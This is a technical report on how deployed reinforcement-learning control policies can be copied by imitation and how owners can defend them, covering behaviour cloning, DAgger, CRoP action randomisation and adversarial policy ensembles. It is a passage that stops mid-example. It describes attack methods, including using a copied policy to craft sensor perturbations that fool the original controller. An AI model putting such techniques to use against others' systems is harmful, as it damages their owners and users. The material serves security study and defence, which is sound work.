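# Defending deployed control policies against imitation: perturbed outputs and query monitoring

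## How can someone copy a control policy, and what can its owner do?

A control policy is a rule that maps what a machine senses to what it does. Robots, vehicles, industrial controllers and game-playing programs all use control policies, which today are usually neural networks. Anyone who can watch the machine act, or send the policy inputs and read its answers, can collect pairs of input and output and train a second network to reproduce them. Owners have two kinds of defence. *Output perturbation* means deliberately changing the policy's actions or answers so that copies are worse or harder to make. *Query monitoring* means testing whether queries from a client or group of clients differ from ordinary use.

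A trained policy is worth protecting because it is expensive to make. *AI Model Stealing under Realistic Threat Models* (Zhuang, 2025), a dissertation from Bosch Research's industrial doctoral programme, lists curated data, expert-tuned objectives and computing time among the costs. Many companies sell the result as a cloud service or embedded software, and its commercial value may collapse if others can reproduce it cheaply.

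The standard toy example is CartPole, a simulated cart on a track with a pole hinged on top. At every step the controller receives the *state*, four numbers giving the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rotation speed. It responds with an *action*, in this case a push to the left or right. The *policy* is the rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Each step with the pole still up earns a reward of one, and the total over an episode is the *return*, at most 200 or 500 depending on the version. The *Q-value* of an action is the expected return from taking it in a given state and following the policy afterwards. When the pole leans right, a push to the right has a high Q-value because it brings the cart back under the pole. A push to the left has a lower Q-value, but rarely a disastrously low one, because a good policy can often recover at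 the next step.

### Ways of making a copy

The *owner* deploys the policy, the *attacker* imitates it without permission, and the *copy* is the resulting policy. The simplest method is *behaviour cloning*, supervised learning on recorded pairs of state and action. The attacker trains the copy's network to give the recorded actions the highest probability it can. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, call behaviour cloning a standard approach to learning from demonstrations. Robot builders routinely use it to train machines on human examples, so an attacker can use existing tools.

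In interactive imitation, the learner also queries the expert during training. The best-known version is DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The learner first trains a copy on recordings of the expert. It then puts the copy in control, records every state the copy reaches, asks the expert for the right action in each one, adds the answers to the training data and retrains on all of it. An attacker can use the owner's policy as the expert, but must be able to query it, because the original would never have reached many of these states by itself.

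An attacker can also use imitation as a starting point and continue with reinforcement learning, that is, trial and error guided by reward. Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, did this with a method called Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations. During pre-training, the network learns Q-values from the recordings, with a penalty that pushes the Q-value of the recorded action above every other by a margin. The copy then acts in the attacker's own simulator and learns from the rewards it collects, while the recordings stay in its training memory. The attacker needs a simulator and a reward signal as well as the recordings, but the copy no longer depends on the original for correction, and its return can exceed the original's.

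### Why small errors grow

A copied control policy's actions affect its next input, so one mistake can lead to more. Suppose a copy is trained on recordings of a policy balancing a pole on a cart. If the copy pushes the cart the wrong way, the pole leans further than it ever did in the recordings. The copy wasn't trained on such positions, so it is more likely to err again. By contrast, mislabeling one photograph doesn't make a classifier more likely to mislabel the next.

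Ross and colleagues state the classic bound for a copy that disagrees with the original in a fraction ε of the states the original visits, over an episode of T steps. The first mistake can come at any step, with a probability of about ε each time, and in the worst case every later step is wrong too. The expected number of bad steps is therefore up to T²ε, compared with Tε if the errors were independent. With one error in a thousand and 200 steps, that is up to 40 bad steps instead of 0.2.

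The same effect appeared in a racing game, Super Tux Kart, on a track from which the kart can fall. Cloning a human driver did not improve with more data, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, which collected one lap (about 1,000 data points) per round, the kart never fell off after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned player got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the recordings had no examples of what to do when standing right up against one.

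This gives an owner less protection against someone who has only recordings than the old bound suggests. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is widely used in practice, can avoid the quadratic penalty. The number of recordings needed grows only linearly with episode length if the original policy is deterministic and applies one rule at every step, and the copy's network can represent that rule. Without further assumptions about the policies, querying the expert interactively cannot do better. In their tests with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the copy's shortfall relative to the total available reward did not grow with longer episodes.

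Continuous actions such as motor torques are harder to copy. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the errors of a smooth, deterministic copy can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that damps out disturbances by itself. The proof covers only learners who never try out the copy, so it doesn't apply to an attacker with a simulator. The paper also identifies other ways to avoid the problem that are already routine in robot learning. One is action chunking, in which the copy predicts several actions from one observation and executes them before observing again. Lazzati and colleagues know of almost no large robot-training effort since 2023 that doesn't use it. Another is the diffusion policy, a generative model that samples its actions. Plain cloning also works if the recordings spread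 widely enough over the possible states, so an owner who adds noise to the machine's movements could make it easier to copy.

### Watching and asking

A *passive observer* sees the policy act but cannot choose the states it meets. Examples include someone who films a warehouse robot and a customer who buys the robot, lets it work in ordinary surroundings and logs what it does. An attacker with *query access* can send chosen states to the policy and receive its actions, for instance through a cloud service. Query monitoring can defend only against the second kind of attacker, because a passive observer sends no queries.

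A passive observer sees states in the proportions in which they occur in practice, known as the policy's *state distribution*, but learns little about states the policy avoids. An attacker with query access can query the policy on any state but may not know which states occur in practice. The 2024 Stealthy Imitation attack is designed to address this problem.

Observations in the field are also less exact than in the laboratory, where experimenters usually give the observer exact pairs of state and action. A camera records movement but not motor commands. In *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking*, Amir, Flageat and Prorok (2025) had to recover a signal from video of robots despite sensor noise, unknown timing, and distortion by the robot's own inertia and friction. They were writing about auditors, but a copier with a camera would face the same obstacles. An attacker with good recordings,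 though, may need nothing else. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), the attacker trains a stand-in from pre-recorded demonstrations of safe behaviour and uses it to prepare disturbances for the real controller, without querying the target in either step.

### The attacks of 2019 and 2020

Few attacks of this kind have been published. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes them as limited, in contrast to the progress made in attacking classifiers.

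Behzadan and Hsu trained CartPole controllers with three common algorithms: DQN, which learns Q-values and picks the action with the highest one, and A2C and PPO2, which adjust the policy directly. They recorded 5,000, 2,500 or 1,000 steps of each controller. A full episode lasts 500 steps, so the smallest set equals two full episodes. Their attacker was passive but had exact states, actions and rewards, and a replica of the environment. They then ran Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations for 100,000 steps. They say this is too short to reach optimal play, but they only needed a model to practice attacks on.

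The first attack used an adversary trained to decide, at each step, whether to falsify the target's sensor readings so that the target takes the action with the copy's lowest Q-value. The targets lost between 478 and 491 points of return, with 6 to 11 falsified readings per episode. These counts are low because the episodes were short. A controller that loses 490 of 500 points survives for about ten steps, so in most runs the adversary falsified the readings at well over half of the steps. CartPole also has only two actions, so the worst action is just the other one, and every attempted falsification succeeded by assumption.

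The second attack is more informative. Behzadan and Hsu computed small changes to the state that flip the copy's action, then made the same changes to the original's input and counted how often its action also flipped. The table gives the average count per 500-step episode.

| Algorithm behind the original | 5,000 observations | 2,500 observations | 1,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 175.1 | 78.2 | 3.3 |
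| A2C | 156.4 | 151.5 | 21.6 |
| PPO2 | 173.9 | 113.0 | 74.7 |

The amount of data matters, and against DQN the attack barely works with 1,000 observations. A defence that makes each observation less informative could therefore be useful, provided that the attacker cannot watch for five times as long. Behzadan and Hsu briefly outlined such a defence at the end of their paper, using constrained randomisation of the policy's actions.

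In *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020) tried to identify the algorithm used to train a policy. Policies trained by different algorithms behave differently on the same task, and an attacker who imitates with the wrong algorithm gets a poor copy. Their attacker runs the policy in its normal environment without choosing the states, and sees actions but not probabilities. They trained 50 controllers with each of five algorithms, recorded 50 action sequences from each controller, and trained a recurrent network to identify the algorithm from a sequence. On CartPole, the network was right 82.4% of the time on average, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy ranged from 54% for ACER to 99% for PPO. When the target's network had one more layer than those in the training set, accuracy fell to 71.6%.

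The attacker then uses the identified algorithm to imitate the policy through generative adversarial imitation learning. One network is trained to act like the original policy and a second to distinguish its actions from the original's, until the difference is small. Copies trained with the right algorithm had a good chance of reaching the full return of 200, while those trained with the wrong one rarely did. In 97% of states, the action probabilities of a PPO copy were very close to the original's. Chen and colleagues report 100% accuracy in return, but their procedure repeats the training until a copy matches the original, so that figure applies to the copy an attacker would keep, not to a typical attempt. They tested the imitation step only on CartPole.

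An attacker who copies a policy can gain a working controller without the owner's investment, or a model on which to rehearse further attacks. The first benefit is smaller than it looks in Chen and colleagues' experiments, because they concede that imitation takes about as many resources as training from scratch, which an attacker who already has the simulator and the reward could do instead. Copying is worthwhile when the owner knows something the attacker does not, such as how to specify a good reward. For rehearsing attacks, it matters more that the copy shares the original's weaknesses than its skill. On the Atari game Pong, Chen and colleagues fooled an A2C policy with 62% of the altered inputs they had built on a model from the same algorithm family, and with 9% to 30% of those built on other families. Against PPO, using the same family hardly helped, with a success rate of 16% compared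 with 15% for the best of the others.

### What the owner can change, and how to judge the result

An owner can alter the actions that the machine executes, alter the answers that the policy returns to clients, or restrict which clients receive answers. Altered actions reach every attacker because anyone can see them, but they also affect how well the machine works. A cart that sometimes pushes the wrong way will sometimes drop its pole. Altered answers can leave the owner's machine unaffected, but they reach everyone who sends queries, including honest clients. Refusing or limiting clients requires a way to identify who is copying, and a wrong guess cuts off a legitimate user. The share of legitimate clients or periods that a monitor wrongly flags is its *false-alarm rate*. Only altered actions help against a passive observer. Withholding probabilities is common advice for classifiers, but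 returning only the chosen action would not have stopped Chen and colleagues, who never used the probabilities.

A defence should be judged by two quantities: the *return ratio*, which is the copy's return divided by the original policy's and should be low, and the return that the deployed policy loses because of the defence. *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles* (Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel, 2020) combines both in one optimisation problem, which keeps the owner's policies near their best while making the observer's clone as bad as possible. Both quantities matter because a CartPole controller that drops the pole at once also yields worthless copies. If a defence lowers a CartPole copy's return from 200 to 80 and the owner's from 200 to 190, the ratio is about 0.4 and the owner's loss is 5%. Random pushing keeps the pole up for about twenty steps, so on the 200-step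 version a ratio of 0.1 already means that the attacker has learned nothing. A copy whose ratio is too low for it to be useful as a product may still be good enough for preparing attacks, as Behzadan and Hsu's half-trained copies were.

Watermarks such as the one Amir and colleagues hide in a robot's movements help identify a policy after someone has taken it, but they do not make a copy any worse and may not survive the copying. When Chen and colleagues imitated CartPole policies that carried an earlier kind of watermark, the copies matched the originals in normal operation but did not reproduce the watermark, which the owner had placed in states that never occur in normal operation.

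## Do random suboptimal actions stop an imitator?

An imitator who copies a policy treats each recorded action as the right one for its state. The policy's owner can make that assumption false by having the policy occasionally choose a slightly worse action. Behzadan and Hsu sketched this defence in 2019 under the name Constrained Randomization of Policy, or CRoP. Piazza and Behzadan developed and tested it in *Mitigation of Adversarial Policy Imitation via Constrained Randomization of Policy (CRoP)* (2021). They aimed to increase the number of recordings and training steps an attacker needs before the copy performs as well as the original.

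### The rule and its cost

CRoP needs a Q-value for every action and two settings. The first, δ, is the probability of playing the best action. The second, ρ, is the largest sacrifice in Q-value that the owner will accept at a single step. At every step the controller does the following:

1. It finds the action with the highest Q-value.
2. It lists as candidates all other actions whose Q-value is less than ρ below the highest.
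3. With probability δ, it plays the best action.
4. Otherwise it draws one of the candidates at random, each with equal probability. If the list is empty, it plays the best action after all.

On CartPole, the defended policy may therefore push the cart in either direction when the pole is upright, but it always pushes the correct way when the pole is about to fall.

The 2019 pseudocode does the reverse, adding an action to the list if its Q-value is *at least* the tolerable loss below the best. The list therefore fills up with the actions that the owner wants to avoid. The accompanying text specifies actions that lose less than the tolerable amount, and the 2021 version follows the text. The 2019 version also has no δ, so the best action is just one entry on the list and, with three alternatives, would come up only a quarter of the time.

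Piazza and Behzadan add two variants that compare an action's Q-value with the value of the previous state instead of with the Q-value of the best alternative. The previous state's value is the expected return one step earlier. The first variant allows an action if its Q-value is less than ρ below that value. The second is stricter and requires the Q-value to be at least as high. After a bad turn, few actions pass either test, so the controller has less room for suboptimal actions than after a good turn.

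The owner's expected loss over N steps is at most N(1 − δ)ρ. On average, at most a share 1 − δ of the steps are random, and each random step loses less than ρ in Q-value. These losses can be added across steps because a Q-value already includes an action's later consequences, assuming the original policy takes over afterwards. For a CartPole episode of N = 200 steps with δ = 0.7 and ρ = 0.01, the bound is 200 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.6 in Q-value units, less than the reward for a single step.

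The guarantee depends on accurate Q-values, which come from a trained network. If the network misjudges an action by more than ρ, the list can include a harmful one. Q-values also usually discount later rewards. At a typical discount of 1% per step, a point lost 100 steps from now counts as 0.37 points. Piazza and Behzadan warn that their constraint limits the expected loss of performance, not the true loss.

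Two estimates of how much data an attacker needs differ enormously. In the first, the attacker collects nearly every possible sequence of best and worse actions. An episode of 200 steps has 2²⁰⁰ of these, or about 10⁶⁰. No learner needs them all, because a network trains on single steps and generalises from one to the next. In the second, the attacker returns to a state and samples again until the best action appears, which takes 1/δ tries on average. With δ = 0.7 that is 1.43 tries, or 43% more observations. This is too low for a real attacker, who usually can't rewind the machine and doesn't know which action is best.

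### What the tests found

Piazza and Behzadan tested CRoP on CartPole and the Atari games Breakout and Space Invaders. The owner's policy was a double DQN agent. The attacker used Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations, as in Behzadan and Hsu's attacks, and had access to the environment and its rewards. Early in training, copies trained on recordings made with CRoP generally scored below control copies trained on recordings made without it.

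The copying method may explain some of this lag. Its penalty favours each recorded action by a margin, which Behzadan and Hsu set at 0.8. When the recorded action is the second-best one, the penalty trains the copy to rate it 0.8 above the best action, while the rewards train the copy to rate the best action higher. The recordings stay in the training memory, so the conflict persists. An attacker who suspected randomisation could phase out the penalty once the copy had a reasonable start. Piazza and Behzadan did not test any attacker who adapts. They argue that CRoP should also hinder behaviour cloning, where it acts like mislabelled training data, but they did not test that either.

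The copies' scores appear only in plots, with no ratio of their return to the original's. A copy delayed early in training could end up at half the original's return or catch up completely, and only the first outcome would protect a product.

The paper's table of step counts gives a better idea of how much the defense hurts the owner's performance. Ten CartPole episodes of at most 200 steps each allow a total return of 2,000. With the basic rule, the defended controller lasted all 2,000 steps, although it played the second-best action in 1,345 of them. With the strictest variant and δ = 0.1, it lasted 1,938 steps, a loss of 3%. Step counts fell further in Breakout, where ten games lasted 51,686 steps with δ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.02, but only 8,450 with δ = 0 and ρ = 0.1. A game ends when the player runs out of balls, so the harsher setting probably hurt the owner's play, though step counts are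 only a rough guide to the score.

The CartPole row for the basic rule doesn't fit its stated settings, δ = 0.7 and ρ = 0.01, as in the example above. With δ = 0.7, the controller should have tried to replace the best action in about 600 of 2,000 steps, but the table gives 1,979. The numbers fit if the two settings were swapped, with δ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.7. The limit on the owner's loss would then be 139 points out of 200, which guarantees little, although the controller lost nothing. Almost no randomness would be left to confuse an attacker either, because with two actions, a controller with δ = 0.01 plays the second-best one 99% of the time wherever ρ allows it. An observer would see a nearly deterministic policy that differs from the original. Two other rows, one for Space Invaders and one for Breakout, also contain step counts that cannot be right.

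### A copy can reproduce the noise

An attacker can copy the owner's action probabilities without knowing which action is best. If the owner's machine pushes right in 70% of its visits to a state and left in 30%, the copy can do the same, and behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss trains it to match these probabilities. A copy with the same action probabilities in every state produces every possible episode as often as the owner's machine does, so it earns the same return on average. Noise that is independent from step to step can therefore only raise the amount of data the attacker needs. The random ensembles that Zhan and colleagues used as baselines confirm this. The same holds for the two variants that use the previous state, since a copy can take the last two states as its input.

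Random actions may increase the number of episodes an attacker must record to make a good copy. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates relevant results by Foster and colleagues. These use the squared Hellinger distance between two policies' distributions over whole episodes, which is 0 if every episode is equally likely under both policies and 1 if no episode can occur under both. With behaviour cloning, this distance shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded episodes. If the original policy is deterministic, the copy's shortfall in return is at most four times the distance multiplied by the largest possible total reward, so it also shrinks like 1/n. If the original is random, the guarantee contains the square root of the distance, so the shortfall may shrink only like 1/√n. The attacker may then need a hundred times as many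 episodes, instead of ten times, to reduce the shortfall to a tenth.

Under a sharper version of the result, this defence is much weaker than it sounds. In that version, the slow term depends on how much the Q-values differ among the actions that the policy mixes. If the actions are all about equally good, the copy loses little by getting their proportions wrong. CRoP mixes only actions that the owner's network rates as nearly equal.

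The attacker can also try to remove the noise by recording the controller's actions in each state and copying the most frequent one. If the controller plays the best action 80% of the time and a single alternative 20% of the time, the attacker's choice is wrong 20% of the time after one observation of that state, about 6% after five, and about 0.4% after 15. If the controller plays the best action only 70% of the time (δ = 0.7), the choice is wrong 5% of the time after 15 observations and about 2% after 25. The resulting copy plays the owner's undisturbed policy and should slightly outscore the controller it imitates.

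When δ is below one half and there is only one alternative, the action the attacker sees most often will be the wrong one, no matter how many observations the attacker collects. The copy still loses little return, because the constraint that protects the owner's return keeps every action CRoP plays within ρ of the best. A copy that always chose the worst of these actions would lose at most Nρ, or 2 points in the 200-step example.

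### Most states come up only once

The majority vote requires the attacker to see the same state many times. In CartPole, exact repeats practically never occur, and a passive observer can't request them. Even if states did repeat, the 5,000 steps in Behzadan and Hsu's largest recording would cover only 333 states at 15 sightings each. With one sighting per state, perhaps 20% or 30% of the recorded actions are second-best, and the attacker can't tell which.

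A neural network partly solves this problem because it learns from similar states together. If the recordings contain a hundred slightly different positions in which the pole leans right, and the controller pushes right in 80 of them, the network will learn to push right throughout that region. This fails where the right action changes between states so similar that the recordings contain too few examples of each. A game such as Space Invaders, where a few pixels can decide whether a shot hits, is presumably harder in this respect than CartPole.

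In such places a badly fitted copy may choose an action that the owner's machine would never take there, and the limit of Nρ no longer applies. CRoP can seriously damage a copy only through such errors of generalisation, which become rarer with more recordings. An owner would want to know how many more recordings this takes on a realistic task. Behzadan and Hsu pointed out in 2019 that the defence requires a model of how accuracy depends on the number of observations.

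An attacker with query access can average out the randomness more easily, by sending the same state 15 times. The owner could prevent this by making the random draw depend on the state, so that the same state always receives the same answer. But then no randomness is left to confuse the attacker, who can copy a fixed policy that is slightly different from the original and almost as good.

### Recovering the policy underneath the noise

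Sriraman and colleagues study the more ambitious goal of matching the reward the policy would earn without the noise. In their model, an expert follows a clean policy with probability 1 − η at each step and otherwise draws an action from a noise distribution, so η corresponds to CRoP's 1 − δ. They prove that a passive learner may need a number of recorded episodes that grows exponentially with episode length, roughly as (1/(1 − η))ᴴ for H steps, even if the noise process is known exactly. This growth becomes a problem once noise replaces more than about one action per episode.

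The proof uses a chain of states with an inescapable trap. In each state, one action leads to the next state and the others lead into the trap. Two candidate policies agree everywhere except in the last state, so an observer can tell them apart only from episodes that reach it. Every noisy action along the way leads into the trap. With noise in 20% of the steps and 49 steps before the last state, about one recorded episode in 56,000 reaches it.

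An owner couldn't use this example as a defence, because the noise that hides the last state from the observer also keeps the owner's machine from reaching it in all but one episode in 56,000. If the last state matters for the return, the action that leads into the trap has a much lower Q-value, so CRoP rules it out. If the last state doesn't matter, the attacker doesn't need to know about it. More generally, as long as the Q-values are accurate, the returns of the noisy and clean policies differ by at most N(1 − δ)ρ, so an attacker who matches the noisy policy gets nearly the clean policy's return. Matching the noisy policy passively takes no more episodes for a long task than for a short one.

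Interactive querying also avoids the need for exponentially many episodes to recover the clean policy. As in DAgger, the attacker asks the noisy expert for an action in every state that the copy reaches. The next state depends on the copy's own action, so a wrong answer spoils one training example but not the rest of the episode. The number of episodes needed therefore grows at most with the square of their length. The following table lists the cases, assuming that the largest possible total reward stays the same as episodes get longer and that the attacker chooses from a finite list of policies that includes the right one.

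| Attacker | Policy to match | Growth in episodes needed as episodes get longer |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Noisy policy, as deployed | None |
| Passive | Clean policy, noise known | Exponential in the worst case |
| Interactive | Clean policy, noise known | At most quadratic |
| Interactive | Clean deterministic policy, noise unknown but limited | None |

In the last case, which is the closest to a real attack, the attacker doesn't know the owner's settings. Without any assumptions, it may be impossible to separate the clean policy from the noise, however much data the attacker has. Sriraman and colleagues prove that interactive queries are enough to do this if α(1 + m) < 1, where α is an upper limit on the share of noisy steps and m is the largest probability that the noise gives to any one action. When there is only one alternative action, as in CartPole, m can be 1. The condition then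 becomes α < 1/2, so the best action must appear more than half the time, as in the majority vote.

The experiments use small language models instead of controllers. In the first, a model learned to add 31 numbers modulo 7 by writing down the running sum after each one. The teacher's noise was deliberately pessimistic. It replaced 20% of the sums with random digits, and once a sum was wrong, everything after it was random. Only about 0.3% of the teacher's solutions were free of errors. Passive cloning learned nothing from three million solutions, whereas the interactive method reached perfect accuracy. The interactive method worked if the copy took its own most likely next step during training or strayed from it only moderately, but more randomness hurt it badly. Standard interactive methods, in which the copy samples its steps freely, also failed.

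In the second experiment, a model with 270 million parameters learned school mathematics from one with a billion. Sriraman and colleagues raised the teacher's sampling temperature, which makes a model choose unlikely words more often, until it solved none of the test problems. Passive cloning then stayed at 0%, but one version of the interactive method still improved on the student's initial 9%. No owner would deploy a model that gets every answer wrong, so the result is better evidence of how persistent interactive learners are than of how well noise works as a defence.

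In some runs with shorter sums or less noise, passive cloning learned faster from a slightly noisy teacher than from a perfect one.

### Noise can teach the copy to recover

Robotics researchers have deliberately added noise to demonstrations since well before CRoP. If something disturbs the demonstrator, the recordings also show how to get back on course, which flawless recordings never do. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) trains a first copy, measures how its actions differ from the demonstrator's, and then adds noise of a similar shape to the demonstrator's commands while recording more data, so that the disturbances resemble the mistakes the copy is likely to make.

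Laskey and colleagues compared the method with plain cloning and with DAgger on four simulated walking and running tasks. It matched DAgger on all four, while plain cloning fell behind on two, including Humanoid, the most complex. On Humanoid, the noise reduced the demonstrator's return by only 5%. An owner might well accept that loss for a defence, but here the noise would have helped the copier. They also had four people teach a real robot to reach a bottle behind other objects in a cupboard. After 40 demonstrations, the robot succeeded 79% of the time with noise and 49% without. With twice as much noise, it succeeded 72% of the time, possibly because the demonstrators had trouble coping with that much noise.

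Laskey and colleagues expect no benefit from noise if the copy can represent the demonstrator perfectly and has enough data. In their simulations, noise of a fixed size, equally strong in every direction, worked badly. But Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, found that such noise is enough. The amount of noise probably explains the difference. Laskey and colleagues used a standard deviation of 1 for every component of the action, whereas the largest noise that Zhang and colleagues describe on a simulated running robot was about 0.4 per component, on a scale from −1 to 1.

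Zhang and colleagues also explain why noise in the recordings improves the copy. They assume that the machine and the policies respond smoothly and that the original policy recovers from small disturbances. If half the recordings contain noise, then for a given error on the recorded data, a copy's total error grows at most linearly with the length of the task, instead of exponentially in the worst case. Random pushes move the machine furthest in the directions where it is most sensitive. A copy's mistakes would grow fastest in those same directions, so the recordings show the most corrections where they help the copy most. The other half must be free of noise because disturbed episodes drift away from the normal course, and a copy trained only on them can keep an error that no amount of data removes.

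All this depends on clean action labels, meaning that the machine executes the disturbed action but the recording contains the action the policy intended. When Zhang and colleagues trained copies on the disturbed actions instead, they called the result on the running robot "catastrophic" at the largest noise level. Copies trained on clean labels still did better than plain cloning at that level.

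CRoP's observer records the actions the machine actually takes, including the random ones, so it doesn't get clean labels. The defence therefore depends on where the owner adds the noise. If the controller issues the right command and something downstream disturbs the motors, a customer who logs the commands gets recoveries with clean labels, which are close to ideal training data. If the command itself is randomised, the log contains wrong labels too. A camera records the executed movement in both cases. An owner who also sells undisturbed answers from the same policy through a server would undo the defence, because an attacker could film the machine to collect useful states and then query the server for the right action in each.

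### Learning from flawed demonstrations

An attacker who can practise in a simulator may not need good labels. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduces D-REX, a method that learns what a mediocre demonstrator was trying to achieve. It first clones the demonstrator, then makes the clone play with more and more random actions. More noise should mean worse play, so the noise level ranks the resulting episodes without scores or human judgements. A second network learns a reward function that gives higher totals to the better-ranked episodes, and reinforcement learning then trains a new policy on this reward.

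Brown and colleagues tested D-REX on two simulated robots and seven Atari games, with partly trained agents as demonstrators. The new policy beat the best demonstration on every task except Pong, where it did much worse than the demonstrator. On Breakout it scored 95 on average, compared with 59 for the best demonstration and 30 for plain cloning. On Space Invaders it scored 1,123, compared with 930 for the best demonstration and 427 for plain cloning. These results are from the best of three training runs.

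Brown and colleagues' demonstrators made mistakes because their training was unfinished, not because anyone had randomised their actions to mislead an observer. Random mistakes should, if anything, be easier for an imitator to handle. Brown and colleagues remark that even plain cloning may do slightly better than a demonstrator whose mistakes are spread roughly evenly at random, for the same reason that the majority vote works. A policy defended with CRoP is also a much better demonstrator than theirs, since CRoP keeps the deployed policy close to its best.

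However, D-REX requires interaction with the environment as well as a recording. Each Atari policy took 50 million frames of play in the game itself. An attacker who has a faithful simulator but no reward function could use D-REX to learn one. Someone who has only filmed a warehouse robot could not use this method and would have to work with the actions in the footage.

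## Can a policy be trained so that watching it misleads?

A copy can reproduce noise that the controller draws afresh at every step. An owner could instead have the controller make one random choice at the start of each episode and keep to it. Suppose a robot can go around a table in two ways and secretly picks one for each trip. The recordings contain both, and a copy that uses only the robot's current position may set off one way and turn back halfway. Zhan and colleagues' defence, Adversarial Policy Ensembles, builds on this idea by training several policies together so that each does the task well, but the mixture that an observer would learn from them does it badly.

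### Training experts against their own copy

Zhan and colleagues call the policies in the ensemble *experts*. A random draw picks the expert for each episode, and the observer never learns which one it was. With unlimited recordings, behaviour cloning produces a copy that takes action a in state s with probability

π_copy(a | s) = Σᵢ p(i | s) πᵢ(a | s).

Here πᵢ is expert i, and p(i | s) is the share of all visits to state s that expert i made. The copy is *memoryless*, meaning its action depends only on the current state.

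The owner wants the copy's return to be as low as possible, as long as the ensemble's return stays above a chosen minimum. Zhan and colleagues turn this into a single quantity to maximise:

J = (ensemble's return) − β × (copy's return).

A larger β means that the owner gives up more return to hurt the copy. With β = 0, this is ordinary reinforcement learning.

No copy exists yet while the owner is training, so the training program has to simulate one. Zhan and colleagues use policy gradient, a standard method that runs a policy, compares the reward after each action with a learned estimate of the usual reward, and makes better-than-usual actions more likely. Each update adds up two gradients:

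1. The program draws an expert, runs it for a whole episode and makes the actions that led to a high return more likely.
2. The program runs the simulated copy. At every step it draws an expert again, in proportion to how often each one has recently been in the current state, and executes the action that this expert picks. Actions that led to a high return then become less likely, with a weight of β.

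The two gradients often push the same probabilities in opposite directions, so Zhan and colleagues used large batches of 4,096 steps per update. Training ran for three million steps in total.

### The grid experiment

They tested the method with two experts on a 10×10 grid with the goal in the top left corner. Each episode starts in a random cell other than the goal. The policy can move up, down, left or right, or stay where it is, and it loses one point per step until it reaches the goal. The shortest routes average about 9 steps. They cloned each adversarial ensemble from a million recorded steps, so that a shortage of data would not explain a poor copy. For comparison, they trained two kinds of ensemble normally but stopped early, one when it was about as good as the adversarial ensemble and the other when its copy was about as bad as the adversarial ensemble's copy.

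| Ensemble | Average steps, ensemble | Average steps, copy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 16.24 | 44.27 |
| Ordinary, similar skill | 16.74 | 16.67 |
| Ordinary, stopped much earlier | 44.59 | 44.52 |

The copy of the adversarial ensemble needs about 2.7 times as many steps as the ensemble. Zhan and colleagues report that performance degrades more than fivefold, but they compare the copy with the shortest routes, so their figure also counts the owner's loss as part of the defence's success. The ensemble takes 80% more steps than necessary, which would be a lot for a delivery robot.

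The experts achieve this by taking detours and, in some places, standing still. In the example Zhan and colleagues illustrate, an expert stands still in each of two cells right next to the goal. The training objective, J, rewards this behavior. With β = 0.6, this ensemble averages 15.27 steps and its copy 45.18, so J = −15.27 + 0.6 × 45.18 ≈ 11.8. Two experts that always took the shortest route would get −9 + 0.6 × 9 = −3.6.

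Zhan and colleagues conclude from the ordinary ensembles that cloning is difficult to prevent but that their method can prevent it. However, the copies of the ordinary ensembles lost nothing for a general reason that should also apply to most adversarial ensembles.

### Why a memoryless copy usually keeps up

A classical theorem about decision processes guarantees that memory and hidden choices don't let a policy do anything, on average, that a memoryless policy can't match. RL Theory's *The Fundamental Theorem*, a page of lecture notes, gives a textbook version. For any policy and any distribution of starting states, there is a memoryless policy that visits each state and takes each action there equally often on average. Its probability of taking action a in state s is

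(visits to s in which the policy takes a) / (all visits to s).

Behaviour cloning estimates this same ratio from recordings. The return is a sum of rewards over visits, so policies with equal visit frequencies also have equal returns. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) covers policies with memory in general and includes ensembles among its examples.

The theorem requires the copy's starting states to have the same distribution as the original's, and a copy that starts somewhere else may do worse. The version in the lecture notes covers discounted returns and discounts visits in the same way, so an attacker would have to give later recorded steps less weight. For tasks without discounting that end at a goal, the theorem holds if the average time to the goal stays below a fixed limit under every policy, as Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018) explain in *Sufficiency of Deterministic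 Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*. Zhan and colleagues' grid doesn't meet this condition, because a policy can stay in one cell forever.

### A ring with four cells

A smaller example, constructed for this report and not part of the published experiments, shows how much this exception matters. A ring has four cells: the goal and cells 1, 2 and 3. Each episode starts in one of the three numbered cells with equal probability. One expert always moves clockwise and reaches the goal from cells 1, 2 and 3 in 1, 2 and 3 steps, respectively. The other always moves anticlockwise and needs 3, 2 and 1 steps, so both average 2 steps.

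In the cells next to the goal, most of the recorded moves come from the expert that is about to reach it. The clockwise expert passes through cell 1 in every episode, while the anticlockwise expert is there only when it starts there, in a third of its episodes. So three quarters of the recorded moves in cell 1 are clockwise. The share is one half in cell 2 and one quarter in cell 3. Behaviour cloning therefore doesn't produce a copy that moves either way with equal probability in every cell, which would take longer, averaging 3.3 steps.

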